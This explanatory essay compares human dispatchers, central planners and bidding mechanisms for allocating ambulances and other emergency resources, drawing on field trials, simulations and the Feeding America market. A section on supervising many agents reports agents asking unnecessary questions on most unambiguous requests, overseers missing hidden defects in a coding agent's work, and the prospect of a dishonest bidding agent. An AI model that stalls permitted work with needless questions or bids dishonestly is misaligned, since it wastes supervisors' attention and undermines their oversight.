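*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes RISE, a system that combined human command with real bidding. The defense contractor Northrop Grumman built it for a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles with RISE at a military training range.

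The commander sets the mission's objectives and plans how to meet them. The operator turns that plan into "tactics" by drawing symbols on a map, for example to have drones scan an area from above. Software splits each tactic into jobs and broadcasts them to the robots. Each robot calculates a bid from its distance to the job, its battery, its condition and a few other factors. A central program compares the bids and awards the jobs. The operator doesn't approve each award, so this is closest to a limits design.

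Taranta and colleagues knew of decentralized methods and had worked with outside teams that used them, but they chose a central program for two main reasons. It gives the operator more control, because the operator can tell when robots will take a task and which ones will probably get it. It also reduces network traffic, which matters when hundreds of radios share the same frequencies. Early versions of the network had become practically unusable with far fewer robots.

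They did decentralize the radio network, so that robots could relay messages for each other if a ground station failed. A system can therefore use a distributed network to survive damage and still have one program make all the awards. But if robots lose contact with that program, they presumably get no new awards until contact is restored.

RISE also has a separate emergency channel that makes every drone land and shut down. This is a sensible default for drones on a training range, but ambulances have no equivalent safe default, since stopping them all would leave patients without help.

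The figure of 174 vehicles needs some context. A health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff worked alongside the commander and operator. Taranta and colleagues also cite a common measure of how many robots one person can handle, called *fan-out*:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If an ambulance needs a decision every 30 minutes and each decision takes one minute, a dispatcher can handle 31 ambulances. If each decision takes three minutes, the number falls to 11. Earlier research found that a person could command about 8 to 12 robots individually. RISE exceeded that number by letting one command cover many robots, so the operator can't examine each award, and human command at that scale mostly consists of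 choosing goals and limits.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

A veto is useful only if the person has reason to doubt the mechanism. If B's out-of-date tracker makes the 13-minute allocation look best, a dispatcher who sees only the same tracker data will probably approve it. Radioing the crew would catch the error, because the crew is a second source of information and can report B's true drive time, but the call takes time that the dispatcher may not have.

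People also tend to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls *automation bias*. They may act on bad advice or overlook a problem that the system failed to flag. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, leads people to reject good advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to change their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so automation bias turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in about 7% of all assessments. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong, since only those could produce this error. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent but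 seemed to make them larger, which is a bad sign for dispatch.

A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides more encouraging evidence. Its staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the software showed some wrong scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Hotline staff are more like dispatchers than pathologists are. They also had the caller's account and other records to compare with the score.

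Governments often require human oversight of algorithms, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people are generally bad at deciding when to override them. Police assigned to oversee an algorithm have followed its wrong advice. American judges have frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

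Ambulance staff may tend to distrust algorithmic recommendations. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) found that specialist dispatchers were reluctant to have an algorithm suggest the dispatch itself. They wanted it to work from much the same information as they did and to show the intermediate steps they would have taken. That makes a recommendation easier to check, but if the dispatcher and the algorithm use all the same information, any errors in it will affect both.

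Simple arithmetic shows how overrides can do harm. Suppose a mechanism gets 50 of every 1,000 allocations wrong. A dispatcher catches 60% of those errors but also overrules 4% of the 950 good allocations. The dispatcher repairs 30 allocations and spoils 38. More generally, if a repair gains as much as a spoiled allocation loses, overriding helps only when

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the mechanism's error rate, *h* is the share of errors the person catches, and *f* is the share of good allocations the person overrules. As *e* falls, the person has to be more selective to do any good.

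Supporters of human command can reply that overruling a good allocation may cause a two-minute delay, whereas stopping a failure like London's in 1992 could save many lives. This is a good argument for keeping the override, but it supports using it for large or unusual failures rather than to adjust routine allocations.

### Supervising many agents

Language-model agents could make the supervisor's job harder. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) outlines an earthquake response in which one agent ranks cases by severity, another allocates crews and equipment, others interpret drone images, and people keep control of high-stakes decisions. The person who approves an ambulance's dispatch would be working from a ranking that software had already chosen, so the agents would help set the objective as well as compute how to meet it.

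*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular work. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With London's roughly 4,100 vehicle responses a day in 2016, that gap would mean about 400 more reviews a day, and no ambulance service would accept 76% reliability. An institution therefore can't tell from a system's accuracy alone how much supervision it needs.

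Agents can also waste a supervisor's attention. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found that the models it tested asked unnecessary questions, such as which draft to send when only one fit the description, on 82% to 93% of unambiguous requests. The researchers used a rule-based program in place of a human supervisor, then had people check its verdicts. In a control room, a dispatcher who gets several pointless questions for each real one might start approving everything.

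These studies involved office and programming work, where supervisors often have more time than a dispatcher does. They mostly tested one person with one agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) points out that earlier work on oversight had not examined agents that operate in deceptive interfaces, a situation closer to what a dispatcher would face with a dishonest bidder.

Better interfaces can reduce some of these problems. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) proposes a system that warns the supervisor of a robot team which tasks are likely to fail, so that the supervisor can reassign them in time. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (2026) describes a clearinghouse in a command vehicle, where agents answer each task with a predicted completion time, chance of success and safety risk. The clearinghouse compares these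 predictions with the results. If B's agent regularly promised 6 minutes and took 9, the commander would have a reason to doubt its next bid. The clearinghouse is an illustrative design without a field trial, and alerts only help with problems their designers anticipated.

Institutions can also limit the workload by using the fan-out formula to set a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. They can narrow the mechanism's limits when staff have time, and decide in advance what happens when they are too busy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. SECAmb requires senior officers who overrule a dispatcher to record a reason. If a service required a reason only for overruling the software, tired staff would find it easier to agree with it. The service could also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. During exercises, it could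 occasionally insert a recommendation it knows to be wrong and measure how often staff notice.

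## Whether mechanisms allocate better than people and central planners

A mechanism is more useful when dispatchers or a central program would have chosen worse, but if it often chooses badly, there is more reason to keep an override. Researchers have tried to measure how much better or worse mechanisms choose, using mathematical models, records of past ambulance calls, an experiment with volunteers and, more recently, tests of language models.

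### What organizational theory predicts

Malone and Smith's *Modeling the Performance of Organizational Structures* (1988) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to compare the production, coordination and vulnerability costs of markets and hierarchies. Production costs depend on how much capacity an organization needs and how long tasks wait. Coordination costs depend on the number of communication links and messages needed to assign tasks. Vulnerability costs are the expected losses when a worker, machine or manager fails. Malone's *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects* (1986) explains the reasoning behind the comparison.

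Malone's examples are mostly car manufacturers, but the four structures in the model also fit ambulances. Suppose a region has ten districts and ten ambulances.

| Structure | Who picks the ambulance | Average wait | Messages per call | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate districts | Nobody has to, since each district has its own ambulance | Longest | 2 | A broken-down ambulance leaves its district without cover |
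| One control room | A dispatcher in charge of all ten | Shorter | 4 | If the control room fails, every district loses service |
| Broker | A broker who tracks all ten for the district managers | Shorter | 4 | If the broker fails, every district loses service |
| Open bidding | Each district's manager, after asking all ten for bids | Shorter | 22 | If an ambulance breaks down, the call goes to another one |

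With open bidding, the 22 messages are ten requests, ten bids, an award and a report that the job is done. As in the contract net, one radio broadcast could replace the ten requests, reducing the total to 13 messages.

The average wait is the same in the last three structures because all three pool the ambulances. Calls come at random times, so one district's only ambulance may be idle while two patients wait in the next district. Pooling lets that ambulance go to one of them, whether a dispatcher, a broker or an auction picks the vehicle. In the model, a market would therefore shorten waits in a region whose agencies run separate fleets, but a joint control room would shorten them just as much. Bidding alone is unlikely to shorten waits for a service that already pools its ambulances.

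Open bidding is the least vulnerable structure, since the failure of one ambulance only delays a call until another takes it, and there is no central office to fail. That supports using a decentralized mechanism where communications or control rooms may be destroyed. Malone's ranking assumes that a short delay does less harm than stopping service in one district, and that stopping one district does less harm than stopping them all. Niman (1992), in *Note—Modeling Coordination in Organizations and Markets*, argued that vulnerability should also include the opportunities lost when a structure makes it harder to adjust to change.

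Open bidding has the highest coordination costs, and its disadvantage grows as the organization does. Malone predicted that information technology would reduce these costs and move American business back toward markets. Today's computers can easily handle twenty-two short messages, so this objection to open bidding is weaker than it was in 1986. But the model leaves out the costs of opportunistic behavior, which worried Williamson, and assumes that whoever assigns a task knows which worker is best for it. It therefore can't show whether bids give a dispatcher better or worse information.

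### How quickly the situation changes

Al-Yafi, Lee and Mansouri (2011), in *Centralised versus Market-Based Control under Environment Uncertainty*, compared a market with a central planner in a simulation. Twenty-five mobile workers had an eight-hour day and 150 jobs of about 20 minutes each. Workers earned points for each job and lost them for travel. The central planner used a simple greedy method and updated everyone's schedule every ten minutes. In the market, agents used a basic contract net and could start an auction as soon as something changed.

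The researchers then added urgent jobs, at average rates ranging from one an hour to one every five minutes, and ran 20 sets of jobs for each method. The central program did better when few new jobs came in, because it could plan the whole day with all the information. The market caught up when a new job came in every five or ten minutes.

A second test explains why. With a new job every five minutes, the researchers varied how often the central program updated its schedules, from every 30 minutes to every minute. The program did worse the less often it updated, while the market's score stayed level. The market's advantage therefore came from reacting immediately, and a central program can do the same if it has current information and enough computing power. London's service received a call about every 17 seconds in 2016, so a planner that updated only every ten minutes would be useless there,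 but dispatch software can recalculate whenever a call comes in. The result is more relevant to a disaster area where reports reach the center late.

Random travel delays hurt both methods about equally, because an agent that noticed a traffic jam could only wait. Al-Yafi and colleagues suggest that experienced workers might foresee jams and avoid them, which would favor a market. They had not yet tested this, so their simulation gives no evidence for or against Hayek's argument about local knowledge.

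The results of earlier comparisons also tend to depend on the information available. Al-Yafi and colleagues describe a 2007 study of transport scheduling in which a market beat two central methods, and they attribute this to a design that gave every agent global information. Another study, on allocating cooled air, found that a market could match central control because its messages conveyed the information a central controller would have had. In RoboCup Rescue, a central method did at least as well as message-passing agents.

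In all of these comparisons, the market did well only when its agents had the information a good central planner would use, or quickly shared it.

### The London records

Schneider and colleagues' study of the London ambulance service is the most direct comparison with human dispatchers. They drew four random samples of 100 calls each from the most serious category in 2016. Each sample covered either one month or the whole year, and either one of London's 33 health areas or all of them.

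For each call, the researchers identified the vehicles that seemed to be idle nearby. Each vehicle's agent bid its estimated drive time, and the lowest bid won. The researchers then compared the winner's drive time with that of the vehicle the dispatcher had sent. They estimated both times with Quest, a routing program built for the London service that uses past speeds of emergency vehicles.

| Sample of 100 calls | Dispatcher's vehicle | Auction's vehicle | Reduction | Auction chose a different vehicle |
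|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, one month | 396 seconds | 205 seconds | 48% | 89% |
| One area, full year | 460 seconds | 155 seconds | 66% | 97% |
| All London, one month | 437 seconds | 170 seconds | 61% | 92% |
| All London, full year | 407 seconds | 187 seconds | 54% | 94% |

In the broadest sample, the auction cut the average drive by 220 seconds, or almost four minutes. A saving of that size would matter a great deal to someone in cardiac arrest. All four differences were statistically significant. Quest's estimates were accurate on average, with a predicted mean of 441 seconds on 2,000 real journeys and an actual mean of 426.

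But the auction's vehicles never made these journeys, and there are several reasons to think that the real saving would be smaller.

The records showed only where a vehicle finished one job and where it was when it left for the next, so the researchers estimated its position while idle by placing it along a route between the two points. A crew that was restocking, taking a break or about to end its shift could look free in this reconstruction. London's dispatchers were already trying to send the closest available vehicle, so it is suspicious that the auction assigned a different one about nine times in ten. Perhaps the dispatchers' software estimated drive times poorly, or perhaps many of the closer vehicles were not available. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

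The researchers also treated every call as independent, so sending an ambulance to one call never made it unavailable for another. In the running example, suppose the dispatcher sent B to call 1 and C to call 2, for a total of 15 minutes. The records would show A as idle both times, so the study's method would send A to both calls and record 4 + 5 = 9 minutes, less than the 11 minutes of the best possible allocation. Two calls in a sample of 100 would rarely compete for the same ambulance, but the thousands of calls outside the samples needed ambulances too.

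Choosing the lowest of many estimates introduces another error. Suppose three vehicles are all really 6 minutes away, but the software estimates 5, 6 and 7 minutes. The auction picks the first and records a one-minute saving that isn't real. Such errors can be large even if the estimates are right on average. The auction looked better when Schneider and colleagues repeated the test with Google Maps, a less accurate routing program, which estimated 768 seconds for the 2,000 journeys that really took 426. The auction's percentage saving was larger in all four samples. In the broadest one it was 62%, compared with 54% for Quest.

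Even if the whole saving were real, it would not show that auctions are better than central planning. When calls are handled one at a time, the lowest bidder is the closest vehicle, and a central program with the same data would have picked it too. Schneider and colleagues suggest that better routing may explain part of the gain, since the service's own software accounted for road type but not traffic. The study is therefore better evidence for good maps and vehicle tracking than for agents.

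The researchers called their work a proof of concept. They proposed that later versions could also consider crew fatigue, equipment and the risk of leaving an area without cover, and present these factors to a dispatcher who makes the final decision. Bids based on these factors would go beyond the closest-vehicle rule, but the experiment did not include them.

### Reassigning ambulances in Madrid

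*Dynamic Coordination of Ambulances for Emergency Medical Assistance Services* (Billhardt, Lujak and colleagues, 2014) studies Madrid's ambulance service, SUMMA112. For the most severe calls, the service sent the closest available advanced ambulance, in the order the calls came in, and an ambulance usually kept the patient it was assigned. The paper tests a system that goes beyond this rule. It reconsiders all assignments whenever a new patient calls or an ambulance becomes free, except those of ambulances that have already reached their patient.

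It uses an auction algorithm by the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas, in which the calls bid for the ambulances. Each ambulance's price starts at zero. Each unassigned call finds the ambulance with the lowest sum of drive time and price, and bids the difference between that sum and the second-lowest one, plus a small constant. The highest bidder gets the ambulance, and the ambulance's price goes up by the winning bid.

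In the running example, A is the best choice for both calls. Each call bids the difference between its next-best choice and A, so call 1 bids 6 − 4 = 2 (its next-best is B) and call 2 bids 9 − 5 = 4 (its next-best is C). Call 2 wins A, whose price rises to 4. For call 1, A's time plus its price is now 4 + 4 = 8, more than the 6 minutes for B, so it bids for B. The total is 11 minutes. As with Max-Sum's replacement costs, nobody pays these prices, and Billhardt and colleagues did not test a version that spreads the calculation across the ambulances. The study therefore compares two dispatch rules more than it compares markets with central control.

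Reassigning an ambulance helps only if it happens soon enough. Suppose A leaves for call 1 and call 2 comes in *t* minutes later. If A continues and B takes call 2, the remaining drives total (4 − *t*) + 9 = 13 − *t* minutes. If A has to return to its starting point before going to call 2, and B takes call 1, they total 6 + (5 + *t*) = 11 + *t* minutes. Turning A around therefore saves time only if *t* is less than one minute. Elsewhere, the ambulance may be able to take a more direct route, or a much closer vehicle may become free, and reassignment will then help even when the second call comes later.

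Billhardt and colleagues report that, in simulations with real patient data, the system reduced average response times significantly. It also moved idle ambulances toward places where new emergencies were likely, which would also help a human dispatcher. The simulation compared the system with the service's rules, so it can't show how often an experienced dispatcher would have departed from them. The system allocated ambulances to minimize the sum of arrival times, which does not count the strain or confusion of sending a crew to one patient and then redirecting it to another.

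According to Schneider and colleagues, an earlier Madrid study by Lujak and Billhardt also found that auctions shortened travel distances and response times compared with first-come-first-served dispatch, using a sample of emergencies from 2009. Schneider and colleagues doubted that the study's combinatorial auction could handle a whole city, but a service doesn't need a combinatorial auction when each ambulance takes one patient.

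### Volunteers against market agents

Few studies have given people and market agents the same task. One that did is *A Comparison of Human and Market-Based Robot Task Planners*, a 2007 experiment by Zarrella, Gaimari and Goodman at MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization. They simulated a coast guard that had 90 minutes to find, diagnose and rescue six sick or injured sea animals, using 33 vehicles in three areas of ocean. Some vehicles had radar that could find an animal quickly but not identify it, some had cameras that could diagnose it, and some could carry out the rescue.

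Every rescue therefore needed at least two vehicles of different kinds, so the researchers let an agent that won a task hold another auction to recruit teammates. Agents earned imaginary money for finishing before the deadline and paid for the time they spent. They also asked for more money if they had rare abilities that another task might need. If a team took longer than expected, the agents passed the loss along to the slowest member, so that they could learn to estimate better.

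Ten teams of three adults tried the same scenario. In each team, one member received reports of new animals and led the team, one controlled 20 sensor vehicles, and one controlled 13 rescue vehicles. Teammates could talk but could not see each other's screens.

The ten human teams completed 19 of their 60 rescue attempts, or 32%. Two teams completed four of the six rescues, and three completed none. The market agents completed five. Zarrella and colleagues report that the agents were much faster than the best human team on three of the four rescues that both people and agents completed. No human team completed the agents' other successful rescue or the one the agents failed.

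Zarrella and colleagues blame limited attention. As the number of simultaneous tasks grew, people took longer to read new messages, while the agents received each update immediately. Headquarters staff in the AtomicOrchid trials reported similar overload, which is a good reason to give software some of the work.

The gap may be smaller for professionals with a reasonable workload. The volunteers had an average of 11 vehicles each, while Zarrella and colleagues mention a realistic exercise for government analysts in which 30 operators handled 145, or about five each. Better alerts might also have helped the volunteers, and nobody tested a team that worked with the agents. The comparison also didn't include a central program, so the result does not show that the agents did better than people because of bidding.

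The ten teams provide useful evidence of how much human performance varies, but all of them faced the same six animals, and the researchers report one result for the agents. A single scenario can show that market agents can form mixed teams and meet deadlines, but not how often they would succeed if the animals appeared elsewhere or the deadlines changed. The simulation also had no noise, and Zarrella and colleagues warn against assuming that the results carry over to more complex situations. They considered it unreasonable to suggest that agents could replace human decision-makers in high-risk work.

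### Teams of language-model agents

The agents in these studies were programs that calculated costs and sent numbers. Agents built on language models can exchange long messages and divide up open-ended work, and teams of them have different strengths and weaknesses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing such agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. It tested 260 configurations, using models from three companies.

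In the simplest arrangement, one agent did everything. In the independent arrangement, agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the centralized arrangement, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. In the decentralized arrangement, agents debated until they reached a consensus, and a hybrid combined a central agent with some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget.

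| Arrangement | Success in financial analysis | Success in Minecraft planning | Average success, all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 46.6% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Centralized | 63.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% |
| Decentralized | 60.9% | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 45.2% |

Teams performed anywhere from 80.8% better than a single agent, for centralized teams doing financial analysis, to 70.0% worse, for independent agents in Minecraft. On average, they performed 0.3% worse.

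The difference came mostly from the structure of the work. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or looked at operations, and the central agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the last. A team had one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could see, so only the third did any necessary work.

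In emergency response, gathering reports from ten hospitals is probably more like the financial task. Choosing vehicles for two calls that both need ambulance A is more like the Minecraft task, because each choice affects the next. A service might therefore use several language-model agents to collect information but leave the allocation to one program.

Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Compared with a single agent, errors were amplified 17.2 times with independent agents, 7.8 times with decentralized ones and 4.4 times with a central coordinator. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' steps, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Independent agents failed 63% of the tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53%, and teams with a central coordinator failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers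 accounted for other factors, error amplification did not by itself significantly predict performance.

The study's most robust finding was that extra agents help less when one agent is already good at a task. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones can do more by themselves, so extra agents may now help less.

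Communication also took a lot of computation. Centralized teams used nearly four times as much as a single agent, and hybrids about six times as much. A curve fitted to the results predicts about 157 rounds of reasoning for a team of ten. If agents for ten ambulances ran these rounds one after another at two seconds each, they would talk for more than five minutes, longer than the four minutes A needs to reach call 1. A simple auction avoids this because each agent sends only a number.

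Kim and colleagues had their decentralized agents decide by debate and did not test an auction, so their results are weak evidence about Max-Sum or the contract net. The results are better evidence that a group of language-model agents will not necessarily beat one capable agent, and they give some support to having a central agent check the others' work.

### Between central and decentralized control

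An institution can choose a middle ground between central control and full decentralization. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tests settings on a scale from 0, where a central controller handles the whole request, to 1, where agents handle it among themselves. Between these points, a coordinator divides the request into pieces and sends each piece at random to the central controller or the decentralized agents. The setting determines the probability of each choice and the size of the pieces.

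The researchers tried 15 settings on five collections of reasoning problems. They tested one collection twice, using agents that had learned from different kinds of earlier problems, which made six cases. An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six, and no setting was best in all of them.

This is weaker evidence for mixing the two approaches than it seems, because 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate. If all 15 were equally good, the best would be an intermediate one 87% of the time by luck. Some of the differences were too large to be luck, though. On two of the collections, every intermediate setting beat both extremes.

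Breaking up the request probably explains much of that. At a setting of 0.0001, the central controller still gets 99.98% of the pieces, so the only real difference from a setting of 0 is that the coordinator divides the request first. That raised accuracy from 22% to 75% on one collection and from 24% to 41% on another, but made little difference on a set of competition mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues do not credit the gains to the mixture itself. They also found that results generally varied less from run to run when the pieces were small.

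For an emergency service, this suggests that dividing an incident into clear tasks may matter more than whether a commander or a group of agents assigns them. Under ICS, the operations chief already does this by turning objectives into assignments. But the experiment used reasoning questions and a single language model, with no vehicles, deadlines or competing agencies.

### Evidence from real emergencies

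None of these comparisons comes from a live deployment or a randomized trial of dispatch. The closest thing to field evidence is the RISE exercise, in which bidding software directed 174 vehicles, but nobody compared its allocations with those of a commander who had the same vehicles. American food banks have bid for donated food in a working market, but they have more than a minute to decide.

A service could start with a low-risk test, running the mechanism alongside its dispatchers without letting it send anyone. For a sample of calls, the control room would ask the crew the mechanism had picked whether they were free and how long the drive would take. This would show how many of the London study's closer vehicles were really available. The service could also use the answers to estimate the mechanism's error rate, which it needs to decide how much supervision is worthwhile.

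A randomized trial would then have to assign whole shifts or areas to the mechanism or the dispatchers. Assigning individual calls would give misleading results, because both sides would draw on the same ambulances. Suppose the dispatcher sends ambulance A to call 1, and it arrives in 4 minutes. The mechanism then handles call 2 with only B and C left, and its best choice takes 9 minutes. The dispatcher would look more than twice as fast, even though the dispatcher's choice caused the second delay. With whole shifts, each side would bear the consequences of its own decisions. The dispatchers should have the same maps and vehicle positions as the mechanism. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from better data rather than a better way of deciding.

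## Whether bids express real need

In the London and Madrid tests, bids were based on drive times, so the lowest bidder was the closest vehicle by the software's estimate. When bidders offer money, their bids also depend on how much they have.

Suppose the two calls come from towns that have to bid for ambulances. Call 1 is a broken wrist in a rich town that offers £3 for each minute saved. Call 2 is a cardiac arrest in a poor town that can offer only £1 a minute. The rich town would wait 4 minutes for A or 6 for B, so it would bid up to £6 for A. The poor town would wait 5 minutes for A or 9 for C, so it would bid up to £4. A therefore goes to the broken wrist, and the patient in cardiac arrest waits 9 minutes.

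Economists would call this allocation efficient, because no change could help one town without hurting the other. The rich town would give up A for £6, but the poor town can't pay that much.

### When prices beat rationing

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compared two ways to share out a fixed supply of something that society wants to go to those who need it most, such as food or medical help. One is to sell it at the price where demand equals supply, and the other is to give everyone the same ration.

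In the model, a person facing price *p* buys

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

units. *A* and *B* are the same for everyone. *ε* is the person's need, which averages zero, and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to that person, which averages one and is higher for the poor. The ideal share is what each person would buy if all incomes were equal, or the average share plus *ε*. Weitzman scores each system by the average squared difference between actual and ideal shares.

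An equal ration ignores differences in need, so its error is V(*ε*), the variance of need. The market responds to need but also shifts each share by *Bp*(*λ* − 1) because of income, so its error is *B*²*p*²V(*λ*). The market is better when

V(*ε*) > *B*²*p*²V(*λ*).

Suppose four towns share 40 units. Two need 13 and two need 7, and each pair contains a rich town and a poor one. With mild income inequality, each rich town buys 2 units more than it needs and each poor town buys 2 fewer. With strong inequality, each rich town buys 4 more and each poor town 4 fewer.

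| Town | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, mild inequality | Market, strong inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 13 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| High need, poor | 13 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Low need, rich | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Low need, poor | 7 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The market is better than the ration when inequality is mild, but when inequality is strong, the market gives the rich town with low need more than the poor town with high need, and the ration is better.

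A second version of the condition needs only data on purchases. The market is better if the variance of everyone's purchases is less than twice the variance among people with the same income. In the example, twice the variance among people with the same income is 18, so the condition holds with mild inequality, where the overall variance is 13, but not with strong inequality, where it is 25.

The income term is proportional to the square of the price, so a shortage that doubles the price quadruples the market's error if nothing else changes. Emergencies tend to cause such shortages.

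Weitzman's ration is so crude because he assumed that nobody can tell who needs more. A control room can partly tell, because call-takers sort patients into categories. If triage separated the high-need towns from the low-need ones, rations of 13 and 7 would have no error. A price could then improve on rationing only by reflecting differences in need within a category, so good triage weakens the case for money bids.

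The model treats need and income as unrelated, although poor districts may have more sick people. It also ignores who receives the money, which Weitzman admitted might be the most relevant consideration.

### Food banks with their own currency

An institution can keep the bidding and remove the effect of wealth by issuing its own currency. Feeding America, a nonprofit that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States, has done this since 2005. Prendergast, who helped design the system, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

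Under Feeding America's old system, food banks waited in a queue, and their places depended on how much food they had received compared with their "Goal Factor," roughly the number of poor people in their area relative to the national average. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refusal counted against it as much as an acceptance. The queue gave each area about the same weight of food per client. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it could offer potatoes to Idaho's food bank when the warehouse there was already full of them.

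To address this problem, the designers created the Choice System, in which food banks bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares. Each food bank gets shares in proportion to its Goal Factor and can't exchange them for dollars. Auctions take place twice a day, Monday to Friday, with about 50 truckloads on offer each day when Prendergast described the system. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to Goal Factor. Bids can go as low as −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting a load that nobody wants.

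Several food bank directors feared that a market would favor the strong, and one member of the design group told Prendergast, "I don't believe in markets." The group added protections for small food banks:

- Sealed bids, with all loads posted at least two hours ahead, prevent large food banks from assigning someone to outbid others at the last second.
- Two or more food banks can bid together and split a truckload.
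- Food banks with a below-median Goal Factor can borrow shares without interest, and repay from at least half of their later allocations.
- A food bank can ask Feeding America's staff to bid for it.
- A committee of three food bank directors can give extra shares to a food bank with an unusual need, such as one in an area hit by a hurricane.

The bids showed large differences in what food banks wanted. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, though the old queue had treated all pounds alike. Food banks that mainly bought lower-priced food ended up with 66% more of it than before and 10% more of the higher-priced food, because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimated that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small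 food banks got 72% more pounds per client than large ones.

About 11% of winning bids from 2008 to 2011 used credit. By the time of the 2017 article, nobody had appealed to the committee and hardly anyone had asked staff to bid for them. Prendergast takes this as strong evidence that the small food banks were not at a disadvantage, although they may also have doubted that an appeal would help.

Altmann's *Choice by Design* used 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old queue. The Choice System was worth as much as having 32.7% more food, and 87.9% of food banks were better off on average. Offering many loads at once accounted for 48% of the gain, and letting food banks show how strongly they wanted each load accounted for 36%. Seeing both calls together also helps in the ambulance example, because the dispatcher can then find the 11-minute allocation.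 But a food bank can wait two hours for a batch of loads to form, while holding call 1 back in case call 2 came in would usually delay a patient without any benefit.

Altmann's estimate, and probably Prendergast's, infers the value of food from the bids. Such estimates measure what food bank managers wanted, and using them to measure clients' needs assumes that managers know those needs.

In Weitzman's terms, bidding with shares nearly removes the income effect while keeping the information about need. Someone still has to decide how many shares each area deserves, so Feeding America kept control of the objective and left much of the rest to bidding.

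Prendergast says the system worked because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day and food banks expect to keep bidding for years. A food bank that loses today can save its shares for tomorrow. In Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula that sold for 40,000, more than its whole balance. It could bid on the next load, but a patient in cardiac arrest can't wait until the district has saved enough shares. The method would suit emergency services better for recurring, less urgent choices, such as which district gets a reserve crew next weekend.

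### When states bid with dollars

In the spring of 2020, American states competed for masks, gloves and ventilators, and they could bid only with dollars. They spent more than $7 billion, according to Associated Press' *States spent over $7B competing for early virus supplies* (2020). An N95 mask, which filters out tiny particles, had cost about 50 cents before the pandemic. According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania spent $35M on plastic face shields in early 2020*, states paid an average of $3, and some paid as much as $11.

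Some governors compared the market for virus gear to the Wild West. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AP: Tight supplies for virus gear cost US states billions* reports that supplies often went to the highest bidder even if the seller had already promised them to someone else. The federal government was also buying, and officials told Route Fifty that federal purchases could conflict with states' efforts to meet their immediate needs (*States navigate shortages, price-gouging and feds to secure PPE, test kits*, 2020).

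It is harder to say whether the supplies went to the wrong places. A former Homeland Security official warned on Good Morning America that governments with the most critical need might go without, but this was a prediction, and the spending records don't settle the question. According to The Hill's *States spent $7B in spring on medical devices, PPE*, California spent the most, followed by Texas, Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington. Maryland and Massachusetts are among the richest states, but Massachusetts and Washington also had serious early outbreaks. Someone who sees only the bids can't tell whether a high bid reflects wealth or need.

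Weitzman's model gives some reason to be suspicious of the market. If the model applied to states and nothing else changed, a sixfold price increase would multiply the market's error by 36. Defenders of the market can reply that high prices encourage factories to make more masks, an effect the model leaves out because its supply is fixed, but this helps only once the new masks arrive.

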